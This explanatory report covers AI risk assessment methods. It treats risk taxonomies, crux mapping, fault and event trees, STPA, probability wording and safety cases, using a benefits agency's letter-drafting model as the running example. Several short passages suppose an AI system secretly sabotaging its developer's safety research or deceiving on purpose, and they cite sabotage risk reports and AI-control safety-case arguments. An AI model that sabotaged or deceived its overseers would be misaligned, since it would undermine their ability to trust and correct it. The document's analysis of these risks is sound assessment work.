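Different frameworks can use the same term for different things. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data in one framework, and to freedom from government surveillance in another. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database built to give people a common frame of reference for such terms. The database holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, and many entries overlap because the frameworks cover many of the same risks.

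A search of academic databases, a check of citations and an initial round of expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that used their earlier decisions to select the next records, and stopped when they no longer found relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and included 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 were added. The team then copied the risks from each included document, keeping the original wording where possible.

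Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using an existing classification, changing its categories where some risks didn't fit and repeating the process until no more changes were needed. They found that some frameworks classified risks by cause and others by the kind of harm, and that one scheme could not do both, so they made two.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of the three has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. An agency could use the domains as prompts:

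| Domain | A possible case at the agency |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | The model makes more mistakes in letters to disabled claimants |
| Privacy and security | A letter contains another claimant's details |
| Misinformation | A letter gives the wrong deadline |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraudsters use a similar model to imitate the agency's letters |
| Human-computer interaction | Caseworkers trust the drafts and stop reading them closely |
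| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | The agency cuts skilled jobs and the remaining work gets worse |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | The model can't handle a rare combination of benefit rules |

The wrong deadline is harder to classify than the table suggests. It involves false information, overreliance by caseworkers and a model that isn't reliable enough, each of which belongs to a different domain. Slattery and colleagues handled such overlaps by putting each risk in the category that fit best. The agency's engineer, caseworker and lawyer might each choose a different category, and the label wouldn't show that nobody checks the date.

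There is also no evidence yet that different people would classify risks in the same way. A single reviewer classified each risk, with team discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would agree. The database contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. It is most useful for showing what other lists leave out. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% of frameworks include risks from interactions between AI systems.

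The database has grown quickly. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The current counts come from version 4, released in December 2025, which the Initiative still listed as the latest in August 2026.

Other projects now use the same categories. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, describe a website where users can choose a subdomain and see the relevant risks, reported incidents and governance documents side by side. They leave users to work out the connections, and warn that the governance documents come disproportionately from the United States. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on the 24 subdomains. Beforehand, six experts filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud, and the researchers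 revised the severity thresholds partly in response. Any team that plans to score risks could do the same to check whether colleagues mean the same thing by "severe".

### MTAIR and the mapping of disagreements

People who use the same terms can still disagree about how the parts of a problem fit together, as specialists do in debates about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project set out to put those disagreements on one map before adding numbers. Davidmanheim (2021) presented a preliminary version in eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, partly to get criticism from specialists.

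The project's map extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of "cruxes", the specific disagreements that underlie a larger dispute. Each point on the map is a question or hypothesis, and an arrow means that the answer to one affects the probability of another. For example, whether advanced AI systems will pursue their own goals affects how likely they are to try to improve themselves, which affects how quickly their abilities might grow. Other parts of the map cover routes to highly capable AI, the effects of safety research, and the ways people could lose control. Two specialists who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can use the map to find which of these questions they disagree on.

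*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the eight posts, explains why the team had to wait before asking experts for numbers. Asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if experts mean different things by it. The team therefore planned to have experts sort cards labelled with terms into groups and explain their choices, and then to compare the results. When the post was written, they had tried this only among themselves, and had found no clear way to summarise the results other than a long discussion.

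By June 2022, the team had a software version that could accept probabilities, described in its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of the write-up of a successor project called AMTAIR, the team demonstrated it with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks the argument for catastrophe into a series of premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) developed this numerical work further. But no full set of outside experts' estimates for the original map appears to be public.

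The qualitative half of the plan therefore got much further than the quantitative half, probably in part because of the amount of work involved. AMTAIR aims to automate this kind of modelling, and its *Preface* describes MTAIR's approach as "arduously manual".

### Whether a shared picture improves a risk assessment

Research on teams gives some reason to expect a shared picture to help, but little of it concerns work like AI risk assessment. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023) mentions studies in board rooms, cockpits, nuclear power plants and locker rooms. Members of a flight crew must already understand one another because they have no time to talk in an emergency. Assessors may need this less, since they have weeks in which to ask each other questions. But an AI assessment depends on combining specialist knowledge, and assessors may not ask about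 a step they wrongly believe someone else has covered.

A crew's performance is also easier to judge than the quality of a risk assessment, because researchers can count the survivors in a simulated disaster. A poor risk assessment may look fine for years, especially if the harm is rare.

There is almost no direct evidence from AI assessment. The MIT repository shows that existing lists are inconsistent and incomplete, but not that assessors who use it find more risks. MTAIR produced a map but did not compare decisions made with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* comes closer. It describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger to humanity tried to identify the sources of their disagreement. Neither side moved far towards the other. Understanding an opponent's reasons evidently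 doesn't guarantee agreement, and the project didn't test whether it makes an assessment more accurate.

A proper trial wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give forty teams the same AI system with ten planted faults, have the members of half the teams draw the system and compare drawings before writing an assessment, and count the faults each team found. No such trial appears to exist. For now, the argument for drawings rests on research from other fields and on the plausibility of cases like the missing date check, which is invented. That is enough to justify an afternoon's work by three people, but not a map of a whole field, which can take years.

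### When everyone shares the same mistake

A team can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose the engineer had presented the first drawing, with the box labelled "caseworker checks the date", at a meeting. The caseworker might have concluded that her colleagues all check dates, and kept quiet because she thought she had been doing her job badly. All three people would then have had the same wrong picture, and a researcher measuring how similar their pictures were would have scored them very highly.

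A ready-made list can have a similar effect, because people tend to stay close to whatever they see first (anchoring). A team that begins with the 24 subdomains will probably list examples of each and feel finished, even though the date problem arises in the handover between two people and fits no single heading. The repository also leaves out any risk that all the earlier authors it draws on missed.

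The remedy is for each person to draft a picture alone, before seeing a list or anyone else's work. A facilitator then compares the drafts and starts the discussion with the differences, because groups left to themselves tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Afterwards, the group uses the list to check for gaps. If the group can't resolve a difference, it should record both versions, as MTAIR did, instead of choosing a compromise that nobody believes. Structured methods for obtaining expert estimates often begin with private answers for similar reasons.

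Separate drafts won't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If the supplier's manual wrongly describes the model as taking its dates from the case file, the engineer, the caseworker and the lawyer may all draw it that way. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the dates in fifty letters with those in the files.

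## Identifying risks and tracing how each leads to harm

Once the engineer, the caseworker and the lawyer agree on a picture of the system, they can use it to look for risks. They describe the system and its setting, list the hazards, and draw a risk pathway for each one, which is the chain of events leading from the hazard to a harm. Then they choose which risk scenarios to analyse. A risk scenario is a specific case of a pathway, with its actors, circumstances and harm. For example, a claimant trusts the wrong date in her letter, sends her evidence nine days late and loses £150.

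A team can identify risks and trace how they lead to harm without using numbers, but every later method depends on this work. If nobody lists a hazard, it gets no score or probability, and readers can't tell from the final figure that it is missing.

### Describing the system and its setting

The Map function in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is American and voluntary, is a common guide to this step. The *AI RMF Core* chapter (2023) divides the function into five parts: establishing the context; categorising the AI system; comparing its capabilities, costs and benefits with suitable benchmarks; mapping the risks of every component, including those from other companies; and describing the effects on people and society.

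For the agency, this means writing down what the model is for, who approves its letters and who can update it. NIST's *Map*, part of an online playbook for the framework, suggests asking whether an alternative without AI would do the job, as an ordinary template might for simple letters. It also suggests asking what "off-label" uses people might find. For example, caseworkers could start asking the model to explain benefit rules while a claimant waits on the phone, and nobody would check those answers.

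After mapping the risks, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with the AI system. If the risks are too difficult to map, NIST suggests that the organisation consider not going ahead.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revised version is in progress. Once it is released, teams that use the framework for ideas may need another source for those subjects.

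### Four ways to look for hazards

Context mapping by itself reveals some hazards, such as the unplanned phone advice. It can miss others because teams tend to describe the official procedure. The agency's description would state as fact that a caseworker checks every draft, and it would not reveal the missing date check.

Prompt questions are more direct. The appendix to the British *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists questions in nine categories, from financial risks to risks to people and the environment. One is whether ways of seeking redress are accessible to everyone, including vulnerable people, which could lead the agency to the claimants who are afraid to complain. But many of the questions are about policies and responsibilities, and a team can answer those by naming a document, without finding any hazard. Another question is whether the person overseeing the system has the expertise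 and information to do so well. The agency would truthfully answer yes, since caseworkers know the rules and have the case file, but would still miss that they don't compare the dates. The toolkit describes its list as a starting point and tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely.

A taxonomy, such as the one in the MIT AI Risk Repository, is quick to go through and reminds people of subjects outside their own field. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) notes that taxonomies mostly organise known risks and usually leave out the viewpoints of particular groups. Taxonomies are therefore likely to miss hazards that are new or specific to one workplace.

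The fourth way is a structured search, which is slower and more thorough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible hazards of an AI system under four headings: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the inputs, access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it can affect. Each heading branches through further levels down to individual hazards. The lowest levels give only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

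Assessors then examine the items on these branches in three ways:

- **Bottleneck analysis.** They imagine one item at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. If an upgrade let the agency's model send letters itself, the caseworker's check would disappear.
- **Competence and incompetence.** They ask what harm the system could do by failing and what harm it could do by succeeding. A wrong date is a failure. But the model might also write so reassuringly that claimants accept decisions they could have appealed.
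- **Interactions.** They ask what two items could do together. A model that summarises well and can read the whole case file might mention a claimant's illness in a letter that her flatmate opens.

The question about success is probably the most valuable of these, because ordinary tests check for errors. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect harms from competence to be larger than harms from errors.

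Checking every combination takes a lot of work, since fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the larger combinations from known or imagined threats instead of trying them all. They chose breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This search could still overlook the missing date check, which comes from the habits of one office, unless someone from that office takes part.

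No published trial appears to compare the four methods on the same system. The agency probably needs only context mapping and prompt questions, followed by a taxonomy to check for gaps. A structured search makes more sense for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the model isn't used in a single office or procedure that the developer could describe.

### Brainstorming with AI agents

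In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents suggested risks before people did. Their tool starts with five roles, such as developer, end user and regulator. It asks a language model, in each role, who else affects the system or is affected by it, then repeats the question for the new roles. Each role becomes an agent in a network, and each agent lists risks after seeing the lists of the agents that feed into it. The tool then ranks the risks by the network position of the agents that raised them. The most novel risks came from a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters with a few links between them, when the ranking favoured agents that connect otherwise separate groups. For a companion chatbot, one such agent played a parent.

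The researchers first compared the tool with simpler uses of language models. They used 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops, starting from a blank page, and that five outside experts had rated. They matched each system's suggestions to these risks and compared the ratings of the matches. On a five-point scale, the tool scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single model and 0.5 points higher than a group of agents without its network.

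This is weak evidence of novelty. Only the 108 of 244 risks that matched something the AI systems produced were scored, so a risk that no practitioner had thought of, the most novel kind, could not be scored. One of the risks with the top novelty rating was over-reliance on the chatbot, which the paper itself describes as documented in earlier research.

The second test is more relevant to a team planning a workshop. The researchers put 40 chatbot users, mostly young and from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams received a report of risks that practitioners had identified, and six received a report with the same number of risks that the agents had identified. All the teams then used a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people start from a topic and repeatedly ask what would happen next.

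| Average risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from agents' risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the agents' list found more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 versus 2.4), but fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 versus 1.5).

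With only 11 teams, one or two talkative teams could account for much of the difference, and the main text reports no statistical test. The researchers also counted and categorized the risks but did not rate their quality, so some of the extra risks may be far-fetched. Still, the result suggests that the list people start from affects what they find. An agency could run such a tool cheaply, but should treat the output like any ready-made list and withhold it until people have written their own lists. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated people can be caricatures, and that the tool must not replace the people a system affects.

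### Fault trees and event trees

Once the team has a list of hazards, it can diagram how each one leads to harm. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. At each level, the team records whether the causes must all occur together or any one of them is enough to produce the event above.

```
A claimant loses money because of a wrong deadline
└── ALL of these happen:
    ├── The letter gives too late a date, because EITHER
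    │     ├── the model counts from the wrong day, OR
    │     └── the case file has the wrong decision date
    ├── The caseworker approves the letter, because EITHER
    │     ├── she doesn't compare the date with the file, OR
    │     └── the case file has the wrong decision date
    ├── The claimant relies on the date and replies too late
    └── The agency refuses her late reply
```

The wrong date in the case file appears twice. If the model counts from the wrong day, a caseworker who compares the date with the file can catch the error. If the file is wrong, the comparison shows nothing, so one mistake defeats two safeguards. Engineers look for such weaknesses by listing the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm. This tree has two:

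- The model counts from the wrong day, the caseworker doesn't compare the dates, the claimant relies on the letter, and the agency refuses her reply.
- The case file is wrong, the claimant relies on the letter, and the agency refuses her reply.

Having ordinary software calculate the deadline from the case file would remove the first combination but not the second.

An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard in turn, showing what happens if the safeguard works or fails.

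```
The draft gives too late a date
├── The caseworker notices ............... no harm
└── The caseworker misses it
    ├── The claimant replies early anyway .. no harm
    └── The claimant replies too late
        ├── The agency accepts the reply ... payment arrives late
        └── The agency refuses the reply
            ├── She appeals and wins ....... payment arrives months late
            └── She doesn't appeal ......... she loses £150
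```

This tree includes two outcomes that the fault tree leaves out because the claimant eventually gets her money in both. A payment that arrives months late could still put her behind on rent. This tree also shows that the agency can prevent most of the harm after the letter has gone out, by accepting late replies from anyone who received a wrong date.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions and using the backward search to check whether the forward search is complete. They also warn that fault trees alone may not be enough for an AI system, which can fail in ways the trees don't include.

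### When every part works as intended

Harm can occur even when no part of a system fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. STPA treats an accident as a control problem in which someone took an action that was wrong for the state of the system, or failed to take one that was needed.

The team names the losses it wants to prevent and draws who controls what, including the information each person gets back. At the agency, managers set targets for caseworkers, and caseworkers approve or reject drafts. For each of these control actions, the team asks what would happen if someone:

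- didn't take it;
- took it when they shouldn't;
- took it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

Suppose a caseworker approves a correct letter after it has waited three weeks in a queue. The claimant's month has been running during the wait, so she now has about a week to collect her evidence. The model and the caseworker made no mistake, the date is correct, and neither tree contains this route to harm. The team then asks why this could happen, and might find that managers see how many letters go out but not how long each one waited.

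STPA can produce a very long list of unsafe actions, and it doesn't show which are likely. It also works badly if the people drawing the diagram know only the official procedure.

### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Catastrophic risks from advanced AI can't be mapped by diagramming an existing office procedure, and descriptions of them are often vague about how the harm would occur. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) labels six of these risks on seven dimensions and traces a pathway from hazard to harm for each. One is gradual loss of control, in which many small changes weaken society until people no longer direct it.

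| Dimension | What it asks | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the harm come from AI succeeding or failing? | Variable |
| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause it? | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several interacting? | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Do the steps follow in order, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Non-linear |
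| Reach | Does it affect only those directly involved, or others too? | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Variable |

The labels suggest general responses. For risks with several interacting agents, Chin recommends mapping the interactions, and for non-linear ones STPA.

Mapping the pathway helps identify more specific responses. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In the example scenario, capable AI spreads widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic needs. Most people want capable AI, so Chin expects little from measures aimed at the hazard itself. He looks instead at how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met, which come later in the pathway. His historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 2010.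 Automated trading had spread over years before interacting trading algorithms helped to erase almost $1 trillion from American share prices in minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

The pathway is easier to use than the labels. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and his summary table labels gradual loss of control "competent" and "first-order" instead of "variable". The label "internalised" is also doubtful, since people could lose their jobs to AI without having used it. The questions are still good prompts. For example, asking about second-order effects might lead the agency to notice that claimants who hear about wrong dates could start ignoring correct letters.

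Each pathway covers a single scenario and has no probabilities. It shows how a catastrophe could happen, which is useful when critics call the idea vague, but it doesn't show whether one is likely.

### How finely to divide a pathway

A team can describe the wrong-date risk in one step ("a letter costs a claimant money") or in twenty. Smaller steps are usually easier to estimate. The agency can't easily observe how often claimants lose money, but it can put fifty wrong dates into test drafts and count how many the caseworkers catch. Smaller steps also show where a safeguard could go, as the event tree did with late replies.

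But a detailed drawing covers only the routes somebody thought of. In both trees, the claimant reads the letter herself. Another claimant might phone the agency to check her deadline and hear the same wrong date from an adviser who has the letter on screen. Adding ten more steps to the existing routes wouldn't reveal this one, and an estimate based on those routes would leave out the losses it causes.

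Detail can also make a drawing look complete when it isn't. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that people shown a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start hardly noticed when major branches were missing. Adding an "other" branch at each fork helps a little, because the team then has to say what might belong there. A step is worth dividing only if the agency could measure the smaller parts or act on them. For example, the agency gains nothing by separating "the claimant opens the envelope" from "the claimant reads the letter".

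### Choosing scenarios and deciding when to stop

The agency might now have forty hazards and a hundred scenarios, far more than it can analyse closely. It can merge those with the same remedy, then keep the ones that could exceed a limit the board has set, such as 10,000 claimants affected by one error. For each important safeguard, it should also keep at least one scenario in which that safeguard fails.

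Any method of ranking risks involves a judgement about what matters. Zhou and colleagues found that ranking risks by the best-connected agents favoured widely recognised problems, while ranking by agents that bridge groups favoured unfamiliar ones. NIST recommends starting measurement with the most significant risks and documenting those that the organisation won't or can't measure. If the agency sets aside the risk of the flatmate opening the letter, it should record that decision and the reason.

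Some tests can reveal gaps in a list of risks, although none can prove that the list is complete. For example, the agency could take twenty past complaints that the team hasn't seen and check whether each one fits a pathway on the list. If three don't fit, the team should add the missing pathways and look for similar cases.

A second check uses two teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 may be about half of the total, which would then be 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Two teams with the same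 training will find too many of the same hazards, which will make the estimate too low.

An AI system could provide the second list, but its list shouldn't be the only one. In the chatbot experiment, 136 of the 244 risks that practitioners identified didn't match any risk suggested by the AI systems.

The tool in that experiment stops adding roles when a round produces none that differ enough from the existing ones, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A human team could similarly stop after two sessions that produce only rewordings of earlier hazards. Those sessions need new participants, such as a phone adviser or a claimant, because the same three people will run out of ideas whether or not the list is complete. The team can also stop early if it has enough information to make a decision, for instance because one scenario is bad enough to delay the launch.

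The agency can stop looking for risks only temporarily. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests reassessing the risks after each trial release and when the underlying model is updated. The agency should also reopen its list of risks when people start using the system differently, for example when caseworkers begin reading claimants the model's answers over the phone.

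## Making and recording a qualitative judgement under uncertainty

Once the agency has chosen its scenarios, it has to judge how serious each one is, and it will make some of these judgements in words. Writing a confident judgement is easier than writing one in which a colleague can find the weak point and which the agency could recognise a year later as wrong.

### A judgement about appeal rights

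One scenario is a letter that wrongly tells a claimant she can't appeal. The team's record of its judgement might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the first year, some claimants will give up an appeal they could have won because a letter denied that they had one. There will probably be few of them, but the harm is serious and often permanent, since the time limit will pass. The agency should not launch until fixed text replaces the model's wording on appeals. |
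| Evidence for | Three of 400 test drafts denied a right of appeal that existed. Caseworkers say they skim the closing paragraphs, where this wording appears. |
| Evidence against | Caseworkers caught all three errors in the test. A leaflet sent with every letter explains how to appeal. |
| Assumptions | The supplier doesn't change the model before launch. Claimants believe the letter if it contradicts the leaflet. |
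| Strength of knowledge | Moderate for the drafts, weak for what claimants do. The team interviewed twelve claimants. |
| What would change the conclusion | Fixed wording in every letter would make the risk minor. If one wrong letter reached a claimant after that, the team would reopen the judgement. |
| Disagreement | The lawyer considers the risk serious even if it affects one person. The operations manager wants to compare it with the errors in letters that caseworkers write unaided. |

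The claim specifies an event and a period, and ends with a recommendation. A vaguer sentence, such as "claimants may be misinformed about their rights", would be true almost no matter what happened.

At three errors in 400 drafts, a year's letters would contain about 1,500 errors before anyone checks them. Caseworkers caught the errors in the test, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. People who know they are being tested read carefully, so the caseworkers would probably have caught the errors even if they skim on an ordinary day. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, based his "analysis of competing hypotheses" on the principle that evidence helps only if it would look different under a rival explanation. In the full method, analysts check every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019 and found mixed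 evidence that it reduced bias, with some signs that it made judgements less consistent. The agency can apply Heuer's principle without adopting the full method.

The strength of the knowledge behind a risk judgement is separate from the size of the risk. Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009 that assessors call their knowledge weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. A low risk rating may call for more research if it rests on weak knowledge, but usually doesn't if the knowledge is strong.

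The entry on what would change the conclusion is easy to get wrong. Suppose the team had written that 200 live letters without this error would be enough to call the risk minor. When checkers find no errors, three divided by the number of letters checked gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. For 200 letters the limit is 1.5%, or 3,000 letters with the error a year. Even finding no errors in 2,000 letters would be compatible with 300 a year.

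### When nobody can defend a number

The team could use its three errors to estimate how often the model goes wrong. Other quantities have no comparable data behind them. Suppose two specialists estimate the chance that an AI system will secretly sabotage its developer's safety research this year, one at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 5%, and the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is about 0.3%. The choice of average changes the answer sixteenfold, and a reader who sees only "5%" may take it for a measurement.

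Cases like this often involve deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND used the term in 2003 for decisions where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely the important inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. Deep uncertainty goes further than ordinary epistemic uncertainty, where people may at least agree on which quantity is unknown. Jackson and colleagues find that analysts of catastrophic AI risks often dispute both the structure of a scenario and the values in it. Most analysts convey this uncertainty through narrative or by describing several scenarios.

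Kaplan and Garrick would answer that a wide enough probability distribution can express any amount of ignorance. This avoids false precision, at least for readers who look at the whole distribution. It helps less when two specialists disagree about what the distribution should describe, because one expects the AI system to deceive deliberately and the other expects it only to make careless mistakes.

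Harms to rights have no common unit, which is another reason to describe them in words. If one claimant loses an appeal and another has her illness revealed to her flatmate, an assessor can explain what is wrong in each case and whether anyone can put it right. But if the agency can afford to fix only one, it will still rank them, and someone should write down the reasons.

Sometimes a decision doesn't need a probability. Lempert and colleagues recommend looking for actions that work acceptably under all plausible assumptions. The fixed wording on appeals, for example, costs little and helps whether or not caseworkers skim and whether or not claimants read the leaflet. This approach is less useful to a developer deciding whether to delay a valuable model for six months, because every option has a serious downside under some assumption. Jackson and colleagues see this as the weakness of purely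 qualitative work on catastrophic risks, which gives little help in choosing between safeguards or setting limits.

### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Analysts have more options than words or a full calculation. In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels at which they can treat uncertainty. The right-hand column applies these levels to the agency's letters.

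| Level | What the analyst provides | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard, with no estimate | A letter can give a wrong date |
| 1 | The worst case | All 200,000 letters are wrong |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | One faulty rule costs 20,000 claimants money |
| 3 | A best estimate | About 200 claimants lose money in a year |
| 4 | A curve showing the probability of each level of loss | Usually 172 to 228 losses, with a 1% chance of about 20,000 |
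| 5 | Several curves, one for each view of what is still unknown | One curve if one letter in 3,300 causes a loss, another if one in 330 does |

The right level depends on the decision. Level 0 is enough if the remedy is easy, such as having ordinary software insert the date. Worst cases are hard to use because someone can usually imagine a worse one, and because an agency that planned for 200,000 wrong letters might never launch a system.

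Upper bounds look more reasonable, but readers can't tell how cautious they are. If an analyst sets each of four independent inputs at a value it has a 10% chance of exceeding, the chance that all four inputs exceed their values is 1 in 10,000. Another analyst might use milder values, and both would call their results "plausible".

Most judgements in words correspond to one of the first four levels, and the writer should make clear which. "This could affect 20,000 claimants" may be a bound or an expectation, and a board would respond very differently to each. Level 5 uses curves to separate what might happen by chance from what nobody has found out, and the strength-of-knowledge entry does roughly the same in words.

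### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant a probability of about 65%, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

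The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this with a calibrated vocabulary that gives each term a fixed probability range. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes the quality of the evidence and how far specialists agree.

In a 2009 study, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave members of the American public sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. People read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and differed widely from one another. Their views on climate change also affected their answers. A larger study in 2014 found the same shift towards 50% in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning, but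 many still gave answers outside that range.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested probability terms from American intelligence guidelines on 924 people. Without guidance, people's readings matched the official meaning 32% of the time. When the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. A table that people could open with a click, or a note that appeared under the cursor, made little difference. A glossary at the back of a risk report is therefore unlikely to help much.

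Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people took the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. A developer who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore alarm some readers more than intended, while others find the word reassuring.

A calibrated vocabulary reduces the problem mostly because its terms have numbers attached. If the agency has a basis for "few claimants", it should write "probably fewer than 50 claimants". Without such a basis, using a defined term will make the judgement look better founded than it is.

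### Ratings that are hard to refute

In 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models to be "very low but not negligible". According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, Anthropic meant that the models posed no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The definition uses "significant" for the chance of an action and "significantly" for its contribution to the outcome. If a model tampered with research and a catastrophe followed years later, Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether the tampering had contributed significantly, and the definition would not settle the disagreement.

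Anthropic gave the same rating, "very low but not negligible", to the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could not tell from the rating whether the risk had stayed the same or grown several times over between the two reports.

Words like these can also hide disagreement. If one member of a committee thinks "low" means 1 in 100 a year and another thinks it means 1 in 100,000, both can sign the same assessment. They would discover the disagreement only if someone asked for a number or they had to decide how much to spend on a safeguard.

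Categories can also lose information that people do have. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts in 2018 and found that rounding the percentages to a few broad categories made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Those forecasters soon learned the outcomes and could learn from their mistakes. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have had no such practice, so the finding supports using numbers more strongly for geopolitical forecasts than for estimates of AI catastrophe.

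### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators made the method well known by requiring operators of offshore platforms to submit safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Whoever writes the case states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together support it, and continues until each rests on evidence. With the fixed wording, the agency's argument about appeals might begin like this.

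```
Claim: no letter misstates a claimant's right to appeal
├── Software adds approved wording to every letter
│     Evidence: a test on 5,000 letters
├── The approved wording is correct for each kind of decision
│     Evidence: the lawyer's review
└── Nothing else in the letter contradicts it
      Evidence: none yet
```

The gap in the last line is easy to miss in prose. The model no longer writes the paragraph on appeals, but it could still write "this decision is final" at the top of the page. Specialists use the term "defeater" for a reason like this, which would undermine a claim if it were true.

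Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

The main danger of a safety case is that someone who sets out to prove a system safe will find reasons to believe it is. In 2006, fourteen people died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. Touzet and colleagues also object that a safety case doesn't aim to cover all scenarios or to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.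 They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, not to be replaced by them.

Several researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the main claim. Suppose that claim depends on ten smaller claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the doubts all have the same cause, it could be as high as 95%, and if no two claims could be false together, it would be 50%. Assessors rarely know how the doubts are related. A 60% result also would not imply a 40% chance of disaster, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed.

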